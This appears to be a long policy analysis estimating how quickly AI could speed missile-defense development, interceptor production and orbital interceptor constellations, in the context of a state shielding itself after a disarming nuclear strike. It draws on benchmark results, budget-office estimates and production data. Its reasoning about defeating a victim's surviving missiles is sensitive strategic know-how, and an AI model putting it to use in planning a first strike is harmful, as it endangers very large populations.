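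The main experiment in *TasteVal* measured something close to k for AI research. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the model's job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They then compared the computing time the model and the baseline attempt needed to reach the same score.

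Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few problems. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

The processor ran one experiment at a time, so a ratio of 2.3 means the same result took less than half the time on the same equipment. If the same speedup applied to the physical work in weapons development, the 12-year program would take 3.6 years. But much of that work is manufacturing, or tests that a program must pass no matter how well its engineers understand the design. If AI could speed up only half of the physical work by this factor, the program would take 5.6 years.

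Even that may be too optimistic, because the *TasteVal* problems gave faster and clearer feedback than flight tests do. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave a precise number. An intercept test gives a hit or a miss, along with sensor data that engineers may spend months interpreting, and GMD has averaged less than one such test a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on quick and clear feedback.

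The models were also worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. This mistake does little harm when the next experiment can start the same day, but a missile program might spend a year building on a test that succeeded by luck.

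The models also did not produce new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and it found that every component already existed in the literature. This matters more for finding submarines, where the attacker may need a new method, than for interceptors, if Pimpale is right that the necessary technologies are already known.

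*TasteVal* also doesn't test skill at choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Other human researchers would agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time, and guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

Weapons programs already save time by choosing tests well. Late testing of the Redesigned Kill Vehicle had exposed serious problems with off-the-shelf parts and with components reused from another interceptor, so the Missile Defense Agency made the NGI contractors test vulnerable parts earlier. GAO found that to finish on time, the agency reserved slots at test facilities in advance, limited the number of parts that needed testing and reused old test data where it could. The program then struggled with a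 backlog of test reports, which AI could presumably have written much faster.

Simulation could replace some tests by predicting their results, but the agency's simulators were not good enough for this. In early 2024, the agency told its testers that it had suspended work on a new all-digital simulator for the next several years. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office warned that because the agency was relying on simulations in place of more flight tests, weak simulations could leave some of the most critical questions about the interceptor's performance unanswered.

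AI could probably build better simulators, and it can make some of them much faster. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. But a faster simulation is not necessarily accurate, so engineers would still have to check its predictions about a new kill vehicle against data from real flights, and they have little of that data.

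More money might allow more flight tests. In 2013 the Pentagon concluded that GMD could carry out three flight tests in two years with extra funding. GAO doubted this because the program had never tested at that pace, its tests had repeatedly been delayed, and the planned tests were getting harder.

### Digital engineering in the Next Generation Interceptor

AI also saves no time on work that an organization won't let it do. The Missile Defense Agency wanted the NGI's digital engineering environment to replace documents and briefing charts. The environment's early years suggest that the Pentagon might also be slow to adopt AI.

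The agency took several months longer than expected to approve software for the new environment, which delayed reviews and raised costs. The contractors had planned to submit their work digitally but had to convert some of it to paper. For the first major reviews, in 2021, they prepared both digital models and traditional briefing charts because the digital system could not yet support a review on its own. Staff had to move data between classified and unclassified networks manually. A Pentagon security agency also refused to approve some network extensions, so the program had to build new networks instead. The contractors put the added cost at tens of millions of dollars.

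Some of this improved with time. By November 2023 officials were reviewing digital submissions without printing them, and even the 2021 reviews had settled some questions on the spot because the data was at hand. But other programs have not moved much faster. In 2026 GAO found that only four of 48 programs had or planned a full digital twin, a virtual model updated in real time with data from the physical system. Several programs said classified networks made it harder to link their data. The Pentagon has required digital engineering in new programs since December 2023, unless the official in charge grants an exception, so a program starting now would probably do better.

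Secrecy is also one of Pimpale's reasons to expect large savings in defense work. Engineers need security clearances, which makes them scarce and expensive, while an AI would need clearance only once and could then run in as many copies as needed. Officials at one program told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside the government, get them cleared and teach them enough to be useful. The NGI's experience suggests that clearing an AI would be slower than Pimpale implies, because the agency would have to approve the software, the networks and the movement of data between them.

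Approvals like these are thinking work, but the officials who sign them set the pace. If they took up a quarter of the thinking time in the 12-year example and AI could not shorten them, p would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 and the program would take 8.8 years instead of 7.7. A government in a hurry could waive many of the rules, but that would put its most secret designs on less protected networks, where a rival's spies might find them sooner.

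## How fast interceptors can be produced

A state would need hundreds or thousands of ground-based interceptors to stop a rival's surviving missiles. The United States added about three homeland interceptors a year between 2004 and 2017. It builds smaller interceptors by the hundred to protect bases and cities from shorter-range missiles. The wars of 2025 and 2026 used up those smaller interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. The Pentagon's attempt to catch up is good evidence of how quickly production can grow.

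### What makes an interceptor slow to build

Much of the difficulty in producing interceptors quickly comes from the solid rocket motor. Workers mix an oxidizer with aluminum powder and a rubbery binder, pour the mixture into an insulated case and warm it for days until it sets. They then X-ray it, because a crack or bubble exposes extra propellant to the flame and can burst the motor. Many motors can set at once, so the setting time does not limit yearly output. But the mixture can explode, so companies work in small buildings set far apart, and raising output usually requires more buildings. Northrop Grumman spent a billion dollars on one plant and doubled its yearly motor production between 2021 and 2026, according to Defense One (2026). It hopes to triple the 2021 level by 2027.

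Smaller parts can also delay production. The Patriot system's newest interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, steers in its last moments by firing some of the roughly 180 tiny rocket motors around its nose. Building 2,000 interceptors a year would take about 360,000 of these motors. Every interceptor also needs a seeker, the sensor that guides it into the target. BAE Systems makes the infrared seeker for THAAD and has signed a seven-year agreement to quadruple its output, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Targets THAAD Supply Chain Bottleneck With Trio of Munitions Production Agreements* (2026).

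The Pentagon cannot quickly replace a supplier that falls behind, because a new company first has to get its parts through qualification tests and prove that its propellant burns at the right rate. There are also few companies to choose from. After the Cold War the Pentagon told defense firms to merge or diversify, and the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Once the interceptors are finished, technicians run acceptance tests and fire a few from the production lots.

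Several weapons also depend on the same suppliers. Visiongain's *US Missile-Defence Deals Reach Deeper into the Supply Chain* describes a $1 billion government investment in L3Harris, whose factories supply the Patriot, THAAD, Tomahawk cruise missile and Navy Standard Missile programs. A crash program for homeland interceptors would probably have to compete with those programs for rocket motors and skilled workers, or pay for new plants.

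### From order to delivery

After Congress funds a batch of interceptors, the Pentagon signs a contract, the manufacturer orders motors and seekers, and its suppliers order their own materials. The first interceptor used to arrive about 24 months later. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found that this now takes 36 months or more because orders have outgrown the factories. Finishing the batch takes another 12 months, and the whole process takes about 52. The increase from 24 to 36 months is probably time spent in a queue, which bigger factories could eliminate, so the original 24 months is a better guide to how long the work itself takes at normal peacetime urgency.

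The Missile Defense Agency bought THAAD interceptors in 2021 that it does not expect to receive until April 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025). The United States has received no new THAAD interceptors since the summer of 2023.

### Current output and targets

| Interceptor | Recent rate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot) | About 600 a year | 2,000 a year by 2030 |
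| THAAD | 96 a year (capacity) | 400 a year by 2032 |
| SM-3 | 214 requested for fiscal 2027 | Two to four times existing rates |
| Homeland interceptors | About 3 a year, 2004–2017 | 20 NGIs, with fielding from 2030 |

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the Patriot target in January as part of a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon. Only two months earlier, one of its executives was aiming for 750 a year by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed's deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. The company followed with a similar agreement for THAAD, whose production is due to reach 400 a year in 2032, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $35B to Lockheed for Missiles* (2026). RTX's SM-3 is a ship-launched interceptor that hits missiles in space.

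The Pentagon has signed contracts worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSE and $35 billion for THAAD, but Congress has not provided all the money. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* calculates that 92 percent of the 3,203 PAC-3 MSEs requested for fiscal 2027 depend on a reconciliation bill, an uncertain source of funding that Golden Dome also depends on. The Pentagon also requested 857 THAAD interceptors, which would take the whole production line almost nine years to build at the present rate, or just over two years at 400 a year.

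Lockheed has not published an annual production target for the Next Generation Interceptor (NGI). Its new factory, which the company describes as scalable, is part of a $250 million expansion in northern Alabama, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Opens Scalable Factory to Build Next Generation Interceptor*.

### What the wars used up

In June 2025, American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and around 80 SM-3s during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. A much larger campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, and in its first 39 days the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, according to a CSIS estimate in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). That is 27 to 37 interceptors a day, while the factory was making fewer than two a day.

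Fighting after the April ceasefire used up more interceptors. Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* gives CSIS estimates that by July the Patriot stock had fallen from 2,330 to about 800 and the THAAD stock from 452 to between 234 and 278. The true numbers are classified. In April, CSIS had put the prewar THAAD stock lower, at about 360.

CSIS expected THAAD and Patriot stocks to take a little over three years to recover. For THAAD, most of that time is spent waiting for deliveries to start and production to rise, since the 174 to 218 interceptors used amount to only about two years of output even at the old rate. Patriot's recovery is also slowed because about half of each year's production goes to allies. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service gave a range of three to eight years for THAAD. JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) estimated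 that building the larger stocks of interceptors and cruise missiles that US defense strategy calls for would take 3.5 to 6 years, even if Congress funded everything.

These shortages can affect decisions about war. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). A leader considering a disarming strike would presumably wait until stocks were full, and a regional war could delay that by years.

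### Why theater interceptors cannot defend a continent

Patriot and THAAD are theater interceptors, which protect a limited area from shorter-range missiles. A warhead from an intercontinental missile arrives at about 7 kilometers per second, roughly twice as fast as one from the medium-range missiles Iran has fired at Israel. THAAD can reach targets 150 to 200 kilometers away, a distance an intercontinental warhead covers in under half a minute.

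The short range also makes it hard to cover a large country. Even if a THAAD battery could protect everything within 200 kilometers, covering the contiguous United States would take at least 64 batteries, and more because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. The United States has eight. Each battery normally has 48 interceptors, so 64 batteries would need about 3,100. An enemy could still aim most of its missiles at one region, where they might use up the local battery's interceptors while those elsewhere went unused.

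GMD avoids this problem by sending interceptors thousands of kilometers to hit warheads in space, so sites in Alaska and California can defend the whole country. That range requires a much bigger rocket. A GMD interceptor weighs more than 20 metric tons, while a THAAD interceptor weighs less than one.

The newest SM-3, the Block IIA, is a partial exception. It destroyed a mock intercontinental missile in a 2020 test, and it can protect a much larger area than THAAD. To estimate the cost of Golden Dome, the Congressional Budget Office designed a hypothetical national shield with a layer of orbital interceptors, 192 Block IIAs at four sites, 180 larger interceptors at three sites, and THAAD, Patriot and another Standard Missile at 35 regional sites. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion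 Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. After a successful first strike, the shield would face far fewer missiles, so theater interceptors around major cities might stop a few that got through the other layers.

### How long 1,000 homeland interceptors would take

If the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, 1,000 interceptors would cover 250 warheads, slightly more than the maximum Winter-Levy gives for one submarine. The same number of NGIs could cover more because each carries several kill vehicles.

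No production rate for the NGI is public, so the table uses GMD's past pace and THAAD's present capacity instead. It assumes that both grow by a factor of a little over four, which is the target for THAAD.

| Production rate | Starting from GMD's pace | Starting from THAAD's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 3 a year: 333 years | 96 a year: 10.4 years |
| With announced growth | 12.5 a year: 80 years | 400 a year: 2.5 years |
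| Ten times that | 125 a year: 8 years | 4,000 a year: 3 months |

GMD's production rate understates what industry could do, because the government never ordered more than a few dozen interceptors. THAAD's rate overstates it, because 400 THAADs weigh about as much as 17 GMD interceptors. Minuteman provides a check, since each missile was heavier than a GMD interceptor and the Air Force fielded about 300 a year between 1962 and 1965. At that rate, 1,000 interceptors would take a little over three years. However, Minuteman did not need a kill vehicle, and kill vehicles have caused much of the trouble in homeland missile defense.

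The table also assumes that the factory is already running at full speed. If THAAD production instead rose in equal yearly steps from 96 in 2026 to 400 in 2032, making 1,000 from the start of 2027 would take 4.3 years instead of 2.5. The first interceptor also takes time to deliver. If that took three years, a factory making 4,000 a year would need three years and three months to deliver 1,000, and doubling its size would save only six weeks. Delivering them much faster would require shortening the time it takes to make a single interceptor.

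### Whether steady orders or AI could raise output quickly

Low demand explains most of the low output. For fiscal 2026 the Missile Defense Agency requested only 37 THAAD interceptors, although Lockheed could build 96 a year. When budgets are tight, the armed services tend to cut missiles before ships and aircraft, because missiles sit in storage unless there is a war. Companies therefore had little reason to pay for spare capacity. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who studies munitions at CSIS, said the Air Force's JASSM cruise missile will recover relatively quickly because the Pentagon has been buying it steadily. He expected Patriot to take four or five years because past orders were small.

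The present targets are therefore not a physical limit. Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at CSIS, told Defense One that the Pentagon had set them before the 2026 war. Defense One judged them too small to rebuild the arsenal quickly. The Heritage Foundation (2026) wants Congress to reward speed and scale continuously instead of letting companies size their factories for minimum yearly orders.

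But extra funding takes years to raise production. The Pentagon began trying to increase production of some munitions in 2022, and the large increases in Patriot and THAAD output are not due until 2030 and 2032. Part of that delay comes from late funding and cautious investment, which a determined government could fix. The rest is the time needed to build plants, install machines, train workers and qualify suppliers.

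A simpler design might save more time than a bigger factory. The Pentagon signed agreements for low-cost cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 of one model, Anduril's Barracuda-500M, in 2027. The Tomahawk, by comparison, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Interceptors may not save as much time, because hitting a warhead in flight is much harder than hitting a building. The Missile Defense Agency is nevertheless looking for an interceptor that costs less than $750,000 and can counter ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Patriot's PAC-3 MSE interceptor costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If the agency succeeds, Pimpale's idea of thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors will look more plausible, though a cheap replacement for Patriot would still not reach an intercontinental warhead in space.

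AI could speed up production by reading X-rays of motors, finding the part most likely to delay the line, and running machines through the night. It could also redesign an interceptor to use fewer specialized parts. A factory that AI runs well might get back to the old 24-month lead time fairly soon. Even then, 1,000 homeland interceptors would take more than five years from the order at the rate Minuteman missiles were built. At 4,000 a year, they would take a little over two years, but someone would first have to build a factory with that capacity. How fast robots could build it depends on how far automation has spread through the economy.

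A government in a hurry could overlap design and production, as the NGI program has, and even stockpile motors and seekers. But if a flight test then showed that the kill vehicle needed a different seeker, the stockpiled seekers would be the wrong part, and suppliers would have to start again.

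## How many satellites orbital interception requires

A ground-based interceptor can sit for decades where its owner expects to need it, but one in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends nearly all its time too far from any given launch site to be useful. Its owner therefore has to buy hundreds or thousands of interceptors to have one within reach when a missile takes off. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach.

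### The geometry

States consider paying for these satellites because the boost phase is the best time to hit a missile. Its exhaust is easy to see then, and its warheads and decoys are still attached to one rocket. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft cannot reach intercontinental missiles in time from safe positions, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk at the American Physical Society's April 2026 meeting.

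The boost phase leaves little time to intercept a missile. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) assumes a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes. Early-warning satellites need about 30 seconds to detect it reliably, and tracking it well enough to aim takes another 15. Wright allows 30 seconds for a decision to fire. The interceptor must also hit at least five seconds before the engines burn out, because by then the missile has almost all the speed it needs. That leaves the interceptor 100 seconds to reach the missile, or 130 if no time is set aside for the decision.

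Suppose an interceptor can move away from its place in orbit at an average of 4 kilometers per second for 120 seconds. Its reach, R, is then 480 kilometers, so it covers a circle with an area of πR². The Earth's surface has an area of 4πE², where E is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. Dividing the second area by the first gives the number of evenly spread satellites that keeps an average of one in reach:

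N = 4E² / R²

For a reach of 480 kilometers, N is about 700. Because R is squared, halving the time quadruples the number to about 2,800.

An average of one satellite within reach of a missile still leaves gaps in coverage. If the satellites were scattered at random, none would be within reach 37 percent of the time. Satellites follow predictable paths, so an enemy could track them and launch during a gap. Wright concludes that partial coverage is in practice equivalent to no coverage.

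Wright's own design uses 2,000 satellites in 20 near-polar orbits, 300 kilometers up, to keep at least one interceptor within about 500 kilometers of any missile launched from above 25 degrees latitude. The formula gives only 650 satellites for that reach. Most of the difference arises because the circles that the interceptors can reach must overlap to leave no gaps, which roughly doubles the number needed. Near-polar orbits also crowd satellites together over the poles, leaving about 30 percent fewer at 25 degrees than an even spread would. The orbits also lie on a slightly larger sphere than the Earth's surface, which accounts for the remaining 10 percent or so.

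A faster interceptor can cover a larger area, but it needs more propellant, plus extra propellant to accelerate the added weight. Wright estimates that the kill vehicle alone weighs 95 kilograms with fuel.

| Distance to cover | Time available | Speed the booster must add | Weight of each satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 km | 130 seconds | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg |
| 510 km | 100 seconds | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg |
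| 955 km | 130 seconds | 9.9 km/s | 19,900 kg |

Using smaller satellites does not help much. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each, lighter than Wright's kill vehicle. Wright found that even a 240-kilogram satellite could reach only about 150 kilometers to the side, so closing the gaps would take about 14,000 of them.

### Published estimates

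The Congressional Budget Office published the most detailed public design in May 2026, as part of its cost estimate for a national shield. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes it at length. The design has 7,800 satellites so that 20 are always close enough to fire two shots at each of 10 missiles launched together. By the formula above, having one in every 390 satellites within reach implies a reach of about 650 kilometers. A reach that long is easier to achieve against slow-burning missiles, and the office allowed for boost phases of three to five minutes.

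Each satellite would cost $22 million on average and last about five years before air resistance pulled it down, so the owner would replace almost 1,600 a year and buy about 30,000 over 20 years. The orbital layer would account for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion total cost. Launch would make up less than 5 percent of that $743 billion, because the office assumed new heavy rockets would cost only $500 per kilogram launched. Further cuts in launch prices would therefore save little unless the satellites also became much cheaper.

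Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, calculated that 1,900 interceptors would cover the globe continuously, with an average of two in reach, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. He thinks orbital interceptors are "not that useful" because they scale so poorly against a salvo, according to Trimble's *Defense Analyst Challenges Space-Based Interceptor Feasibility*. Defense One reports that his design for a shield costing roughly $1 trillion over two decades could stop only five missiles in the boost phase, along with 50 hypersonic weapons and 50 warheads in midcourse.

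The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that it would take about 16,000 satellites to intercept 10 solid-fuel missiles like North Korea's Hwasong-18, fired in quick succession. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. According to the 2026 talk, a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. By Wright's timeline, a boost that short would cut the interceptor's flight from 100 seconds to 70 and double the number of satellites needed.

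Pimpale gets 100,000 interceptors by assuming that stopping one missile requires 10,000, the size of the original Brilliant Pebbles plan, and multiplying by a salvo of 10 missiles.

| Estimate | Published design | Satellites per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 7,800 for 10 missiles, two shots at each | 780 |
| American Physical Society | 16,000 for 10 missiles | 1,600 |
| Harrison | 1,900 for an average of two interceptors in reach | 1,900 |
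| Wright | 2,000 for at least one interceptor in reach | 2,000 |
| Pimpale | 100,000 for 10 missiles | 10,000 |

Pimpale's figure of 100,000 interceptors looks too high. At the budget office's ratio, that many could engage 128 missiles launched together, far more than one submarine carries. But Pimpale's price looks very low. Pimpale puts the cost of the constellation at about $20 billion, half for launch and half for interceptors at $100,000 each. At the budget office's $22 million per interceptor, the same number would cost $2.2 trillion.

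Pimpale starts from a 1988 projection that Brilliant Pebbles would cost roughly $1 million each in today's money, then assumes that AI and mass production cut this by about 90 percent. A one-ton spacecraft would then cost about $100 per kilogram, only a few times the price of a new car by weight. Most of that ton is propellant, which is cheap, but the rest includes infrared sensors and thrusters that have to work the first time. The $1 million figure is also untested, since nobody ever built Brilliant Pebbles in quantity.

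### Objections to the budget office's design

Tom Karako of CSIS objected that the budget office had to assume the number and types of interceptors in the shield. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported his point that no air defense can protect a whole country all the time. A government that chose to cover less could buy less. This matters more for the ground-based layers than for the orbital one, whose size depends on where missiles might be launched and how many are launched at once.

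Gen. Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of something the Pentagon is not building. He says it extrapolated from an early-2000s architecture meant to defend small areas, and left out AI, advanced computing and directed-energy weapons. David Mosher, who directs the office's national security analysis, replied that it had based its estimate on the president's executive order because "nobody knows what they're building yet". Mosher accepted that new technology might lower costs over time but said that high-energy lasers in space were not ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*.

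Powerful lasers would change the number of satellites required far more than faster computing would. Faster computing could at most eliminate the decision time, leaving the interceptor longer to fly. Lengthening that flight from 100 seconds to 130 cuts the number of satellites by about 40 percent if the interceptor's average speed stays the same. A laser beam arrives almost instantly, so its reach would depend on its power and optics, and one satellite might fire at several missiles. If AGI made powerful orbital lasers practical, most of the estimates above would no longer apply. But even Pimpale thinks lasers are better suited to identifying warheads than to destroying them, at least on short timelines.

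Guetlein has also conceded that orbital interceptors may prove too expensive to build, according to Defense One.

### Facing only the survivors

Most of these designs are meant for an enemy with its arsenal intact. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* estimates that stopping 50 to 100 missiles would take thousands or tens of thousands of orbital interceptors. Pimpale expects at most a few dozen missiles to survive a disarming strike, and thinks submarines are the launch platform most likely to escape.

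A victim with 20 surviving missiles would have slightly more than the 16 on one of Russia's newest submarines. If it fires them all together from one area, the attacker needs 20 times as many satellites as it would for one missile. That is 15,600 at the budget office's ratio, between 32,000 and 40,000 at the ratios of the Physical Society, Harrison and Wright, and 200,000 at Pimpale's.

Missiles are much easier to stop if they are launched over a longer period. Satellites at an altitude of 300 kilometers move at 7.7 kilometers per second, so each one crosses a circle with a 480-kilometer radius in about two minutes at most, and others replace it. Different interceptors are therefore in range of a missile launched a few minutes after the first. Missiles are also easier to stop if their launch sites are far apart, because sites more than about 1,000 kilometers apart do not share interceptors.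 The table applies the simple formula to each case, with two shots at every missile.

| How the victim launches 20 missiles | Satellites needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Together, from one area | 28,000 |
| One every 15 seconds, from one area | 7,200 |
| One a minute, from one area | 2,200 |
| Together, from 20 widely separated places | 1,400 |

These figures are averages with no allowance for gaps, so a real constellation would have to be two or three times larger. But the differences between the rows are large enough to affect fielding time. Pimpale assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute, yet multiplies the constellation by the full number of missiles, as if they were all launched at once. At one missile a minute, several thousand satellites might be enough. The attacker's risk is that submarines can fire faster, as a Soviet submarine did in a 1991 exercise when it launched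 16 missiles in under four minutes.

Mobile launchers carry one missile each, and the survivors would probably be far apart and unable to communicate, so they would be closer to the bottom row. A victim could also change rows by keeping two submarines close together to fire a larger salvo, although Pimpale points out that this would make them easier to detect.

The number of satellites required also depends on the latitude of the launch. A near-polar constellation has almost three times as many interceptors within reach of the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, as within reach of Hainan, where China bases submarines. Hainan, at 18 degrees north, is below the latitudes that Wright's constellation fully covers.

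An attacker has some advantages that a peacetime defender lacks. It could decide in advance to fire at anything that rose from the victim's territory or the nearby sea, which would save the 30 seconds otherwise spent deciding. But Wright warns that firing at the earliest moment wastes propellant, because the target missile's path is still uncertain. The attacker would also have less reason to fear that the victim would shoot down satellites to open a hole in the defense before launching. Pimpale expects few anti-satellite weapons to survive, and those that did might be poorly coordinated with the remaining missiles.

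Interceptors within reach of a missile can still miss it. If each shot had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, two shots would stop a missile 96 percent of the time, but the chance of stopping all 20 missiles would be only 44 percent. If each missile carried eight warheads, about six warheads would get through the orbital layer on average. Four shots at each missile would raise the chance of stopping all 20 to 97 percent, but would double the size of the constellation.

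### Midcourse interception and decoys

The attacker could try to stop the remaining warheads later in flight. The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026). With that much time, orbital interceptors could be much slower. If an interceptor had 15 minutes and averaged only 1.5 kilometers per second, the formula would give about 90 satellites in orbit for each one within reach, though the formula is only a rough guide over so long a flight.

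But by then the missile has released its warheads and decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. The victim can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. Air resistance separates the decoys from the warhead during reentry, but only in about the last 30 seconds.

Decoys multiply the number of targets. Twenty submarine-launched missiles with eight warheads each would release 160 warheads, and firing four kill vehicles at each warhead would take 640. If every warhead came with nine decoys that the defense could not rule out, the defense would face 1,600 objects and need 6,400 kill vehicles. Pimpale hopes AI could cut the cost of a large ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million and fit it with tens of kill vehicles. A few hundred of these interceptors would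 carry close to 6,400 kill vehicles. But the victim could respond by adding more balloon decoys, which weigh far less than kill vehicles.

Working out which objects are warheads would be cheaper than intercepting all of them. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse that boils off a thin layer of its surface. The recoil would visibly push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. To check 1,600 objects in 20 minutes, the lasers would together have to check more than one a second. Pimpale calls directed-energy weapons high-risk.

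The Pentagon's new radar in Alaska uses a longer wavelength than specialists usually recommend for identifying warheads, because the longer wavelength was cheaper. Wright notes that the shorter wavelength would have measured an object's length about three times as finely. Moving the interceptors into orbit would not solve the problem of identifying warheads. If they struck early in midcourse, the sensors would have less time to watch the objects before the defense had to choose which ones to attack.

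The American Physical Society concluded that the present midcourse system cannot be expected to handle more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles within 15 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. That forecast does not assume AGI, which could extract more information from the sensor data. But software can separate a warhead from a decoy only if the sensors record some difference between them. To know what difference to look for, the attacker would need good data on the victim's decoys, and the victim has good reason to hide its best ones until it uses them.

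## How fast satellites can be built and launched

An orbital shield would need thousands of satellites, each lasting about five years. SpaceX already builds and launches satellites at that scale, while the Pentagon has struggled to deliver a few hundred. An interceptor program would resemble both efforts in some ways, so its timeline depends on which parts could move at SpaceX's speed.

### Falcon 9 and Starlink

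SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew 165 times in 2025, according to PitchBook (2026). Including five tests of Starship, its much larger successor, the company accounted for about 52 percent of the world's orbital launches. Most of the flights carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Forrester's *SpaceX* (2026) counts 3,180 Starlink satellites launched that year, almost nine a day.

Launches have since leveled off. SpaceX (2026) reported 78 in the first half of 2026, down from 84 in the same months of 2025. The number of Starlink satellites launched rose from 1,489 to 1,589 because each rocket carried more of them. Forrester called this the company's best half-year for launches, although only the satellite count rose. Dexter (2026) reported in *SpaceX неудержима* that the 100th launch of the year came on August 22, a pace that was still about 156 a year.

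No competitor is close to SpaceX's pace. The Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, almost twice as often as all of China's rockets combined, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). That would put China's total at around 90. China plans two networks of more than 10,000 satellites each, Guowang and Qianfan, but each had fewer than 200 in orbit at the end of 2025.

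Other American companies are also far behind. Regulators required Amazon to deploy 1,600 satellites by July 2026, but it had launched only about 150 when *Spacex* (Ricker 2026) reported that it was asking for an extension. In late June Blue Origin was still preparing to return its New Glenn rocket to flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). Starlink therefore shows what one exceptional company can do, and a crash program that relied on SpaceX would stop whenever a fault grounded the Falcon 9.

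### Starship

SpaceX designed Starship to be fully reusable and to carry 100 metric tons to orbit. In May 2026 the company expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year (*The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams*, 2026). It did so on September 28, on its 14th flight, almost three and a half years after the first. Starship released 26 of SpaceX's new V3 satellites (CircleID, *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*), although the mission was shorter than planned and two of the rocket's 39 engines shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026).

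SpaceX has yet to recover both Starship stages from an orbital flight, and it must do so routinely before Starship can fly cheaply and often. It planned to catch both at the launch pad on a 22-hour mission that launched on November 13, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* (2026). The flight deployed another 26 satellites, but the booster, or first stage, came down in the water (Sexton, *Starship Test Flight 15 Has a Clean Launch but No Tower Catch*, 2026). The launch tower did catch the upper stage (Dinner, *Relive Starship’s historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch*, 2026).

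Starship flew four times between May and November 2026, about once every two months. SpaceX plans more than 100 flights a year by 2028, a sixteenfold increase in about two years, according to Sacra's *SpaceX at $15.5B/year growing 18% YoY*. Annual Falcon 9 flights grew six- to sevenfold from 2020 to 2025, and at that rate Starship would reach only about 40 flights a year by 2031. SpaceX's prospectus listed Starship delays first among the risks to its business, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

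But Sacra calculates that just 20 Starship flights could carry as much as all 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025. SpaceX's own figures give a similar result. It put 1,102 metric tons into orbit in the first half of that year, and a full year at that rate would take 22 Starship flights.

### Military satellites

The Pentagon created the Space Development Agency in 2019 to buy satellites more like a commercial company, ordering a new batch every two years. The agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles, at an expected cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. An attacker would need a similar network to aim its interceptors.

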